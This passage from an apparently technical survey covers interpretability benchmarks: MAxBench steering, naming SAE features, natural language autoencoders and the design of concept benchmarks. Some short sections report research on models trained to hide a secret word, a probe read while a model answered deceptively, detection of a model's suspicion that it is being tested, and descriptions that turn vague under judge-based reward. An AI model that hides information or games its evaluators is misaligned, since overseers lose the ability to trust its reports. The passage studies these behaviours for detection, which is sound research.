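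Two more methods, ReFT-r1 and the ordinary difference in means, give a single direction. The SAE gives the directions of several features that best separate the concept from other text. A mixture model divides activation space into 9,000 clusters and gives the one most specific to the concept. The last method, spline fitting, draws a smooth loop through the averages for each day of the week. It needs values with a natural order, so Appapogu and colleagues report it only for days.

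#### Sampling and inserting points

If the region for animals is right, every point in it should make the model write about some animal, and the points together should cover many animals. The tester draws 30 random points for each of five everyday instructions, which gives 150 answers. While the model writes, the tester replaces its activation h with a blend of h and the sampled point s:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

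The tester reduces the strength α as the answer goes on so that the model can finish its sentence sensibly. They also choose a spread for the random coordinates q that keeps the points about as far from the origin as real activations.

A language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, then judges the answers. It scores fluency and instruction-following as in AxBench. For the concept, it gives 2 points to an answer that mentions a real animal, 1 to an answer such as "He bought a used Jaguar last week" and 0 to an answer with no animal. Appapogu and colleagues use this to measure exclusivity, meaning that the region contains only the concept.

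#### The diversity score

The new part is completeness, measured by the diversity of the answers. The judge lists every animal mentioned and assigns it to one of six categories, such as mammals or birds, or to "other". The tester then computes the entropy of the animals and of the categories, which measures how evenly the mentions are spread, and divides each entropy by its maximum.

Take a miniature test with eight answers, in which four mention a dog, two a cat, one an eagle and one a salmon. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the entropy is

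½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

Eight different animals would have an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the diversity of animals is 1.75/3 = 0.58. The categories are less even, with six mammals, one bird and one fish. Their entropy is 1.06 bits out of a possible log₂ 7 = 2.81, so their diversity is 0.38. The diversity score is the sum, 0.96 out of 2, while eight dogs would score 0.

The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the concept, fluency, instruction and diversity scores. It is more forgiving than AxBench's score because the tester averages each score over the answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one of two answers is perfect and the other is fluent and relevant but has no animal. AxBench's method gives them 2 and 0, an average of 1. Averaging first gives 1 for concept, 2 for fluency and 2 for instruction, and the harmonic mean of these three is 1.5. Scores from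 the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

#### What the methods scored

The table shows MAxBench scores out of 2, averaged over the concepts. "Random sampling" is a baseline that keeps the concept's average b but moves away from it in random directions.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Difference in means, affine | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
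| Mixture model | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Random sampling around the average | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Difference in means, one direction | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |

The affine methods clearly beat prompting on the smallest model, but prompting did better on the three larger models, as it did in AxBench. The five affine methods scored between 1.54 and 1.59 on Gemma-3-1B, with standard deviations of about 0.11 to 0.13, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

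Random sampling scored 1.39 on Gemma-3-1B with no information about the concept except its average activation. Most of the affine methods' success on this model therefore comes from starting at that average activation, and the directions they recovered add only about 0.2. The gap is larger under AxBench's stricter average, where random sampling scores 0.84 and the affine methods score 1.22. Random sampling fails on the other models, and Appapogu and colleagues infer that the directions matter more there. The inference is reasonable for Gemma-3-27B, where the text stayed fairly fluent. It is weaker for Llama and Qwen, where fluency fell to 0.64 and 0.27, because random sampling may have failed by disrupting the models' ability to write coherent text.

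The low scores for single directions are also hard to interpret. Appapogu and colleagues describe a procedure in which these methods have no offset b and the random coordinate follows a bell curve centred on zero, so half of the points lie on the side that leads away from the concept. They sample the SAE's directions in the same way, although an SAE feature can never be negative and an SAE always adds a constant when it rebuilds an activation. Some of the advantage of affine regions could therefore come from the sampling method. They also tried the usual practice of adding the single directions to the activation, but the answers then tended to mention the same few examples.

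#### Does the shape matter?

Days of the week are the best case for a curved region, since some models arrange them in a circle. On Gemma-3-27B, the closed curve scored 1.93, ahead of prompting at 1.87 and the best affine method at 1.84. However, the curve passed through all seven days, while the affine methods were missing some. With days withheld, the curve scored 1.84, matching the best affine method. On Llama-3.1-8B, even the complete curve scored 1.71, below all five affine methods. A flat region that contains the circle may produce names of days just as well. Another test would be needed to find out whether the model uses the order of the days, such as moving one step along the curve and checking that Monday becomes Tuesday.

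Appapogu and colleagues also ran the methods on a control set of unrelated nouns, such as "king", "rain" and "bus", which should not form a region. On Gemma-3-27B, and for some methods on Qwen, some real concepts scored lower than these nouns. The researchers suggest that the concepts may have shapes that none of the methods can describe, or that the methods failed to find them. Another possible explanation is that the score is high for any set of points from which a model readily produces the listed words, even if those words are unrelated.

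#### How far the scores reach

MAxBench measures exclusivity less strictly than RAVEL measures isolation. Suppose a region mixes animals with farming, so that every answer mentions a cow and a tractor. Each answer would still get full marks for animals. The score falls when the concept is missing, but an extra concept lowers it only if it makes the answer less fluent or a worse response to the instruction. A version of RAVEL's third step, in which the judge also checks for changes in concepts that should have stayed the same, would detect the mixture.

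High diversity is open to a similar doubt. With factor analysis, Gemma-3-1B mentioned animals outside the training examples 72 times, compared with 6 times with ReFT-r1. The affine region therefore does more than reproduce its examples. But it need not contain a separate point for each animal, because once something leads the model to name an animal, the model can draw on all it learned about animals in training.

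The benchmark is also small. Its six concepts are all groups of nouns or dates, and none cover tense, sentiment or politeness. The final scores rest on five instructions, one layer per model and one judge. Appapogu and colleagues acknowledge that such judges don't always agree with people. For each concept and method, they report the result for whichever number of directions scored best, which favours methods with several settings over prompting, which has one.

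### When steering and recovery come apart

A direction can push the output towards a concept without being the model's representation of that concept. For example, adding a direction for leashes would produce plenty of dogs, so a judge checking the output for animals would count it as a success. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar result in a Llama model. When researchers added a vector for the task of naming a country's capital to an early layer, 88% of the answers were correct. But when they applied the model's own output weights to later activations, the right capital was among the top ten words in fewer than 6% of cases. The vector started a computation that led to the answer, rather than pointing to the answer itself. Hewitt's trained vectors are a more artificial example.

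Conversely, a feature sometimes tracks a concept that the model doesn't use for the behaviour in question. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that uses Gemma-2-9B's activations to predict whether a statement is true. The researchers told the model to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

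Removing features that were on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that matched only the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the features that matched only the probe shifted the probe's own reading more than removing the shared ones did. In the fairest version of the experiment, Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The difference in changed answers was smaller there, at 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for those that matched only the probe, so the latter still affected the model's answers, but less than the shared ones did.

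In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", whether or not the statements were true. The features affected the model's answers, but a label such as "truthfulness" would be a poor description of that effect.

A feature can also contribute to the model's computation and still be useless for steering. Hoang and colleagues removed the same SAE feature in many different contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. Few features had the same effect each time. The effects varied most for features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing a copying feature lowers the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and of an unrelated word in the next, because the feature helps copy whichever word the prompt contains. It would therefore score low on AxBench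 for every concept on the benchmark's list.

For these reasons, a failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a feature is wrong, and a successful one doesn't establish what the feature represents. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a variable from the activations and steering with the same direction is a stronger test than either alone. For the plural feature, a tester would check its values on new sentences, then swap those values between sentences and see whether the verb, the tense and the topic change. If the leash direction were proposed as a feature for animals, it would fail the first check because its values would stay low for eagles and salmon.

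## Scoring concepts that are described in words

An SAE returns tens of thousands of unnamed features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model name them. They also score the names, because a wrong name can invalidate a test of a good feature.

### How a feature gets its name

*Transluce* is a system that describes neurons, and *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) outlines its procedure, which is typical:

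1. Collect the texts on which the neuron or feature is most active.
2. Have a language model read these texts and write several candidate descriptions.
3. Have a second language model predict, from each description alone, where the feature will be active.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activity and keep the description that predicts best.

The system also groups neurons that are active together and gives each group a title. The procedure does not check these titles against activations, so they are less reliable than the descriptions.

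The third step can be done in several ways. In simulation, the second model predicts how active the feature is at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, the model predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a given text. In fuzzing, the tester highlights a token and the model predicts whether the feature is active there. Simulation costs more than detection or fuzzing because it needs a strong model.

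The research group EleutherAI points out that simulation can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains the word "stop" ten times, and a feature is active only on the five that follow a negation. The description "the word 'stop'" predicts activity on all ten, so half of these predictions are wrong. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is still 0.71, because the description correctly predicts no activity on the other 990 tokens.

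### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Detection has a similar weakness if the test texts are easy. Suppose a feature is active on texts about pets, and the candidate descriptions are "pets", "animals" and "dogs". An easy test uses the 50 texts on which the feature is most active (45 about dogs, 5 about cats) and 50 random texts (2 about wild animals). A hard test uses 50 texts from the feature's whole range of activity (25 about dogs, 25 about other pets) and 50 texts about wild animals.

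| Description | Test | Active, predicted active | Active, predicted silent | Silent, predicted active | Silent, predicted silent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Easy | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Animals | Easy | 50 | 0 | 2 | 48 | 98% |
| Dogs | Easy | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 95% |
| Pets | Hard | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Animals | Hard | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Dogs | Hard | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 75% |

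The easy test barely separates the three descriptions and doesn't show how badly "animals" would do on ordinary text. The random sample suggests that out of 1,000 texts, one is about pets and 40 are about wild animals. If so, "animals" predicts activity on 41 texts and is wrong on 40 of them. Its F1 score is 0.98 on the easy test and about 0.05 on ordinary text.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores for this kind of fault. The first test took the labels for a correct description, which mark where the concept is present, and deleted half of them at random, as if the description were too narrow. The second test added labels, as if the description were too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the overlap between active and labelled inputs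 divided by their union. But correlation failed when it was computed only on the most active inputs plus random ones, as it had been in several well-known studies.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) still uses an easy test. A language model writes one description of a feature from up to five of the samples that activate it most, and the researchers compute F1 on other active samples and random inactive ones. F1 is one of the five sound scores, but testing against random inactive samples is unlikely to reveal that a description is too broad. The paper presents the score only as a lightweight measure of confidence.

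A feature can also score high while standing for more than one thing. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron that responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet had an automated interpretability score of 0.93. Two other mixed neurons scored 0.64 and 0.79. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is. Partly random SAEs also scored nearly as well as trained ones on this kind of measure.

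Most descriptions cover only the inputs that activate a feature. Shone and Dunlap note that the automated description of the neuron that promotes "John" does not mention John. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability publication, describes ten groups of three to five features that looked alike on standard summaries, although only one feature in each group had the steering effect under study. For the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all appeared to be about blue, but the texts that most activated one of them were not specifically about blue. To learn what a feature does to the output, a tester needs a description of that effect and a separate test of it.

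### Scoring a feature without naming it

A poor score can mean that the feature is incoherent, or that the first language model described a coherent feature badly. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) avoid this ambiguity by scoring features without descriptions. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if no one can put the difference into words.

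Their main method is intruder detection. A reader sees five short excerpts and has to pick the odd one out. Four of them activate the feature, and the intruder activates only other features. Markers highlight the tokens where the feature is active in those four, and random tokens in the intruder. The four come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the tester can score weak and strong activations separately. A reader who guessed at random would be right 20% of the time.

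Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from SAEs on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time on the excerpts with the strongest activity. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 then did the same task. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, though people usually found the features somewhat easier.

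The other method, example embedding scoring, replaces the reader with a small model that turns each excerpt into a list of numbers. The tester checks whether a new excerpt that activates the feature is closer, by cosine similarity, to other excerpts that activate it than to excerpts that don't. With an off-the-shelf embedding model, the scores had a correlation of 0.42 with human intruder scores. This rose to 0.78 after Paulo and Belrose trained the model on a similar task. The correlation with human intruder scores was 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection, so two scores that both rely on descriptions can rank the same features quite differently.

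Intruder detection can give a high score to a feature that mixes unrelated concepts. Suppose a feature is active equally often on chess and on cooking, and the intruder is about something else. The feature's four excerpts split two and two with probability 3/8 and all share a topic with probability 1/8. In both cases the intruder is the only excerpt without a partner, so a careful reader finds it. With probability 1/2 they split three and one, and the reader has to guess between two odd ones. The expected accuracy is therefore 75%, well above the human average for real features. The method also can't show whether a feature represents the past tense, reported events or news style, because a reader could find the intruder in each case.

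Paulo and Belrose used a variant of this test to check whether the strength of a feature carries meaning, which matters for a graded target like ConCA's. All five excerpts activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. A language model found a weak intruder among the strongest excerpts 51% of the time, but a strong intruder among weak ones only about 13% of the time. If each feature only marked whether one concept was present, both figures should be near 20%, the rate expected from guessing. If strength measured a concept's degree, the two should be about equal. Neither account fits most of these features, although the language model's limits may explain some of the difference between the figures.

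### Turning an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces descriptions directly, without a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns one activation h into a text z of a few hundred tokens, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained:

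share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always predicting h̄ gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Without initial training, the verbalizer produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both parts on these guesses. The share explained was 0.3–0.4 after this training and rose to 0.6–0.8 after further training on reconstruction.

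#### Tests with a known answer

In some tasks, the tester knows one thing that the activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five such tasks, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA.

Descriptions are easier to score when researchers know what secret a model was trained to hide. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and gave the difference to a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The resulting text revealed the word for most of the models.

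Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the model's behaviour as an answer key. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had misled the model. A judge then had to work out from the NLA's text alone whether the square had misled it. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

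For some beliefs, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested, there is no known answer to check a description against. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues instead changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion. Rewriting test prompts to look more natural generally reduced mentions of testing in the NLA's text, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested made them more or less frequent, as expected. These results support a link between the mentions and the suspicion, but they don't show how strong the suspicion is.

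#### Why good reconstruction is not enough

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that reconstruction tests only whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation. If the verbalizer always wrote "baking" for texts about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to translate "baking" into the activation for dogs. Reconstruction would then be excellent even though every such description was false.

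Something close to this happens in practice. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a summer 2026 project in the MATS research programme, trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses, and the other from statements that Claude had deliberately made false. By the end of training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. A judge rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims as plausible, and 0.7% of the second's. The first NLA's plausibility had fallen from 21% while its reconstruction improved.

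The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on paragraphs about the last token explained 67% of the variance. The second is that false claims may be related to the text in a consistent way that the reconstructor can learn. Their model and training set were small, and the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with claims that were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Yet it explained only 61% of the variance, less than either small NLA.

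Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information does not depend on exact wording. But this check would not catch the "baking" case, because a paraphrase or translation keeps the false topic.

They also tested individual claims by deleting them. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. In another test, Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the NLA's text to mouse words, turned both versions into activations and steered Claude with the difference between the two. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though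 steering succeeded only about half the time. This shows that the edited text can affect the output, but not that the rest of the description is true.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, on whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. The individual claim seems the right unit for scoring concept recovery too. A description that gets the topic right and the tense wrong has recovered one concept and missed another, and a single reconstruction score would not show which.

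### Four tests of neuron descriptions

In their November 2026 study of neurons, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description. They tested the descriptions in four ways:

- **Detection.** A judge used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Mode classification.** This test is about telling apart the roles, or modes, of a neuron that has several, such as one that responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.
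- **Simulation.** The judge predicted strong activity token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off and used the predictions in its place, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- **Input synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is the least informative of these, because random text makes an easy test. Simulation is more demanding, because the predictions have to work when they replace the real activity inside the model. Paulo and Belrose tried a similar replacement with SAE features in 2025 and got mostly negative results, although Tigges and colleagues limited theirs to strong activity. Input synthesis can expose a description that is too broad. If a neuron for pets is described as "animals", a text written from that description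 may well be about lions and not activate the neuron. The method can't expose a description that is too narrow, such as "dogs", because a text about dogs activates the neuron as predicted.

### How reliable are LLM judges?

All these tests except human intruder detection rely on a language model to read, predict or grade, and some models are too weak for this. On the intruder task, Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.52, compared with 0.76–0.83 for four stronger models.

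Adding more judges may not help much. The four stronger models' scores agreed more closely with one another (0.80–0.90) than with people's scores, so the models may share errors that averaging would not remove. Part of the gap between models and people could be noise, since people's scores were based on only 10–20 prompts per feature and the models' scores on 100. In a smaller comparison, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87.

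Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to answer questions about an activation and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. Questions can also suggest an answer. One model invented an explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. An NLA receives no question, so it doesn't get this cue.

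A model can also give a plausible answer by reading the text instead of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their tasks. Bazzani and Mossing therefore had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language, either from the document or from NLA descriptions of a few activations. The descriptions gave better results for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question they tried. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the documents alone. The advantage of the descriptions therefore depends on which model reads the text, so a benchmark should use a strong model reading the text as its baseline.

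As another control, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps the list of candidate concepts fixed and swaps in a different activation. If the candidates' ranking stays the same, it can't have come from the activation.

The most direct way to check a judge is to compare it with people. To check a judge that looked for mentions of testing in NLA texts, two members of Fraser-Taliente's team graded 186 descriptions by hand. They agreed with the judge on 97%. They also ran the judge on 50 ordinary coding conversations. It flagged two, and both were about designing tests. For a different task, two researchers graded 22 reports and adjusted the judge's instructions until it agreed with them. That agreement is weaker evidence because they tuned the judge on the same reports.

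Training against a judge can also make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded an NLA for claims that a judge could verify as true and penalized it for false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which made them harder to prove wrong. Restricting the reward to the last 50 steps made claims more accurate and did little harm to most other scores, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected by steering. A score for the truth of descriptions therefore needs to be paired with a score for how specific they are, because otherwise vague descriptions would score higher than specific ones.

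## What a larger benchmark would need

Liu and colleagues hope their work on ConCA will lead to larger and more diverse benchmarks. After auditing SAEBench, Chanin likewise asked for more datasets, of more kinds, for each measure, and for features to be selected reproducibly instead of randomly. Neither gives a size or a design, so the numbers and designs below are ours unless we name a source.

### How many concepts

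To compare two extraction methods, a tester averages each method's scores over the concepts and looks at the gap between the averages. The gap varies from concept to concept, so an average over a few concepts can mislead. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest gap that a test of language models can reliably detect with a given number of questions. It works in the same way for concepts:

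δ = (1.960 + 0.842) × s / √n

n is the number of concepts, and s is the standard deviation, across concepts, of the difference between the two methods' scores. The value 1.960 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a true average gap of δ.

If s is 0.15, a test with 27 concepts can detect a gap of 2.802 × 0.15 / √27, or about 0.08. Detecting a gap of 0.03 would take (2.802 × 0.15 / 0.03)², or about 196 concepts.

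The value of 0.15 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Liu and colleagues report how much ConCA's average score varies between random seeds, but not how much the scores vary between concepts.

| Standard deviation s | Smallest detectable gap with 27 concepts | Concepts needed to detect a gap of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 87 |
| 0.15 | 0.08 | 196 |
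| 0.20 | 0.11 | 349 |

The value of s can differ between comparisons on the same benchmark. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about tests of video models, where a smaller gap is enough to distinguish two systems that seldom disagree than two that often do. Comparing two variants of ConCA might therefore require fewer concepts than comparing ConCA with an SAE.

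With s at 0.15, the 27 relations are enough to separate ConCA with layer normalization from the batch top-k SAE, since the gap is about 0.10 or more on all five models. The comparison with the p-annealing SAE is less secure because ConCA leads by only 0.05–0.10, and by less than 0.08 on three of the five models. A test with 27 concepts would detect a true gap of 0.05 only about 41% of the time. ConCA's lead on all five models is some reassurance, but the five results are not independent because they all use the same 27 relations.

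The formula also assumes that the concepts are independent, but ConCA's relations overlap. Miller recommends a correction for groups of related questions, which tripled the standard error on one reading test. ConCA has three such groups: the six verb-form relations, the four translation relations, and the comparative and superlative relations. In the worst case, two methods would differ by the same amount on every relation within a group. The 27 relations would then be worth about 10 independent ones, and the smallest detectable gap would be 0.13. Averaging within each group first, so that each of the 18 underlying concepts counts once, would reduce it to 0.10.

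Using more texts per concept reduces the part of s that comes from measurement noise, but not the part that comes from real differences between concepts. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compares 19 ways of combining the activations for a long passage into one list of numbers. Its target is 1,000 passages with each concept and 1,000 without it. Agarwal set the smallest detectable difference, 0.05 in AUC, before running the main experiment, which is good practice that few others follow. That many passages per concept make the scores precise for PoolBench's 17 concepts, but they provide much less evidence about how the methods would rank on other concepts.

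### Which concepts

Miller's formulas treat the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population. ConCA's 27 relations are not a random sample, so even a precise average over them would not support a conclusion about concepts in general. A larger benchmark should include a description of which population its concepts come from and how they were selected, since each available source has its own bias.

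| Source | What it offers | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical databases and taxonomies, such as WordNet | Many words sorted by meaning | Mostly nouns, and nothing that takes a whole sentence to express |
| Sentences annotated by linguists | Tense, number, case and similar concepts in many languages | Only grammar, and mainly in well-studied languages |
| Existing labelled datasets | Ordinary texts with labels | Properties that someone had a practical reason to label, such as the sentiment of reviews |
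| Lists written by a language model | Concepts of any kind, at little cost | Familiar concepts that are easy to put into words |
| Descriptions of SAE features | Thousands of specific concepts | Concepts that SAEs find, which may favour SAEs |

AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of SAE features. For MAxBench, Appapogu and colleagues chose six concepts partly because earlier studies had used them to examine the geometry of activations. This choice makes the results easier to compare with earlier work, but it favours concepts already known to have an interesting geometry.

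Drawing concepts from several sources would help if the benchmark recorded where each one came from. A tester could then check whether methods rank differently depending on the source. If SAEs did well only on concepts from SAE descriptions, their overall average would be misleading.

A random sample from the combined list would still be mostly nouns, because the list has so many of them. The benchmark should therefore divide the concepts into groups, or strata, and draw from each. We suggest four types of concept and four structures, with examples in the table.

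| | Two values | Several unordered values | Ordered values | Nested values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | Singular or plural | Grammatical case | "Big", "bigger", "biggest" | Pronoun, then possessive pronoun |
| Semantic | Living or not | Country | Year | Animal, then dog, then spaniel |
| Discourse | Whether a sentence answers a question | Cause, contrast or example | How recently the text mentioned a person | Contrast, then concession |
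| Stance | For or against a proposal | Anger, fear or joy | How certain the writer is | Disapproval, then moral disapproval |

A benchmark of about 196 concepts would have about 12 in each of the 16 cells. Under the same assumptions, the smallest gap it could detect would be 0.03 overall, 0.06 within one type and 0.12 within one cell. It could therefore support a claim that method A is slightly better on average, but not that it is slightly better on stance. Detecting a gap of 0.03 within each of the four types would take about 784 concepts.

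The sample should also include both common and rare concepts. SAEs tend to recover common features and miss rare ones, which an average over common concepts alone wouldn't show. Some concepts should appear in several languages, since a feature can detect an English phrase and miss its French translation. Each of these concepts should count only once in the average, because its versions in different languages aren't independent.

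The benchmark would also need more varied texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) argues that researchers should test interpretability methods on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. An explanation that works only on familiar text does little to help researchers anticipate surprising behavior. These inputs would be a sensible addition, but most would need their own answer key, since gibberish, for example, has no clear tense or stance. They could still reveal false alarms, such as a politeness feature that activates on random words.

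### Separating concepts that occur together

Many concepts are correlated in ordinary text, so features that mix them can score well. For example, news reports have more past-tense verbs than recipes do. Writing texts with every combination of values would solve this, but 20 two-valued concepts have 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations.

An orthogonal array needs far fewer texts than covering every combination of concept values. It is a table in which every pair of columns contains each combination of values equally often. The smallest useful example covers three two-valued concepts in four texts instead of eight.

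| Text | Tense | Number | Negated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barks. | present | singular | no |
| The dogs do not bark. | present | plural | yes |
| The dog did not bark. | past | singular | yes |
| The dogs barked. | past | plural | no |

A larger benchmark could use an orthogonal array, in which each row sets the concept values for a text. For 20 two-valued concepts, 24 rows are enough. Each pair of concepts has each of its four combinations in six rows, so no concept predicts another. A feature that mixes two concepts would score much lower on these texts than on texts where the two are strongly correlated.

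Using fewer texts can make a concept indistinguishable from a combination of others. In the four texts above, negation occurs exactly when the sentence is present plural or past singular. This is the "odd concept" from the discussion of identifiability, so a feature for it would get a perfect score as a feature for negation. Such confusions are weaker in the 24-row array but don't disappear. Adding a mirror image of each row, with every value reversed, removes them, because every combination of values for any three concepts occurs equally often in the resulting 48 rows.

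One array also has too few texts for matching. With 32,768 unrelated features and only 24 texts, our earlier formula gives a chance level of about 0.72. Filling the array 50 times with different words and topics would give 1,200 texts and a chance level of about 0.12.

#### Where the design breaks down

Some combinations of concepts are impossible. A text can't mention a spaniel without mentioning a dog, yet a 24-row array with both concepts would require six such texts. If the tester deletes those rows, the two concepts have a correlation of 0.5 in the remaining 18. For nested concepts, it is better to test the general concept on all texts and the specific one only on texts where the general one is present, for example by comparing texts that mention spaniels with texts that mention only other dogs.

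Other combinations are possible but strange, such as a polite insult or a legal contract in baby talk. The model may process these texts unusually, so a feature could fail on them and still work well on ordinary text. Testers should therefore score features on both kinds of text. LIBERTy instead uses causal graphs, which produce more plausible combinations but leave the concepts correlated.

A human or machine writer may also fail to express all 20 values in one text. If each value had an independent 94.2% chance of being expressed, the average Toker and colleagues measured for LIBERTy, only about 30% of texts would express all 20. The benchmark would therefore need to score features against the values readers find in each text, then check that these values are still balanced.

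For the same reason, nobody could write a natural text with 200 prescribed properties. A benchmark of that size would need about ten separate arrays of 20 concepts, which would cover only 1,900 of the 19,900 possible pairs. Concepts that a method is likely to confuse, such as toxicity and anger, should go in the same array. Concepts with many values need more rows. For example, pairing six kinds of animal with seven days of the week takes at least 42 texts, one for each combination.

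### Quality controls

#### Checking the texts and labels

The first control is to look for unintended edits. A benchmark for single concepts should show people both texts and ask them to list every difference, without telling them which difference the writer intended. Automatic checks can find simpler faults. In PoolBench, some of the texts without a concept are rewrites of texts with it, and Agarwal allowed the two to differ in length by at most 25 tokens so that length would not reveal which text had the concept.

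Several people should then judge each text, and the benchmark should keep all their answers, not just the majority verdict. Testing a graded target such as ConCA's log-probability requires all the answers, and many of them for each text. If four of five raters see the plural in a text, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all readers who would see it runs from about 38% to 96%. With 16 of 20 raters, it narrows to between 58% and 92%. Showing some texts to the same people twice would help separate real ambiguity from carelessness, since a careless rater will often give a different answer the second time. Even a precise share of readers is only a stand-in for the probability that the model assigns to the concept.

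#### Checking that the model represents the concept

Testers can't use a concept to tell good methods from bad ones if the model does not represent it. If the model did not represent a third of the concepts, a true gap of 0.06 between two methods on the rest would shrink to 0.04 on average across all the concepts. Before comparing methods, testers should therefore train a probe for each concept and measure its accuracy on words left out of its training. Appapogu and colleagues instead checked the model's predictions. The intended word, such as "Egypt" at the end of a sentence about the Great Pyramid, was among the model's five most probable next words at least 70% of the time.

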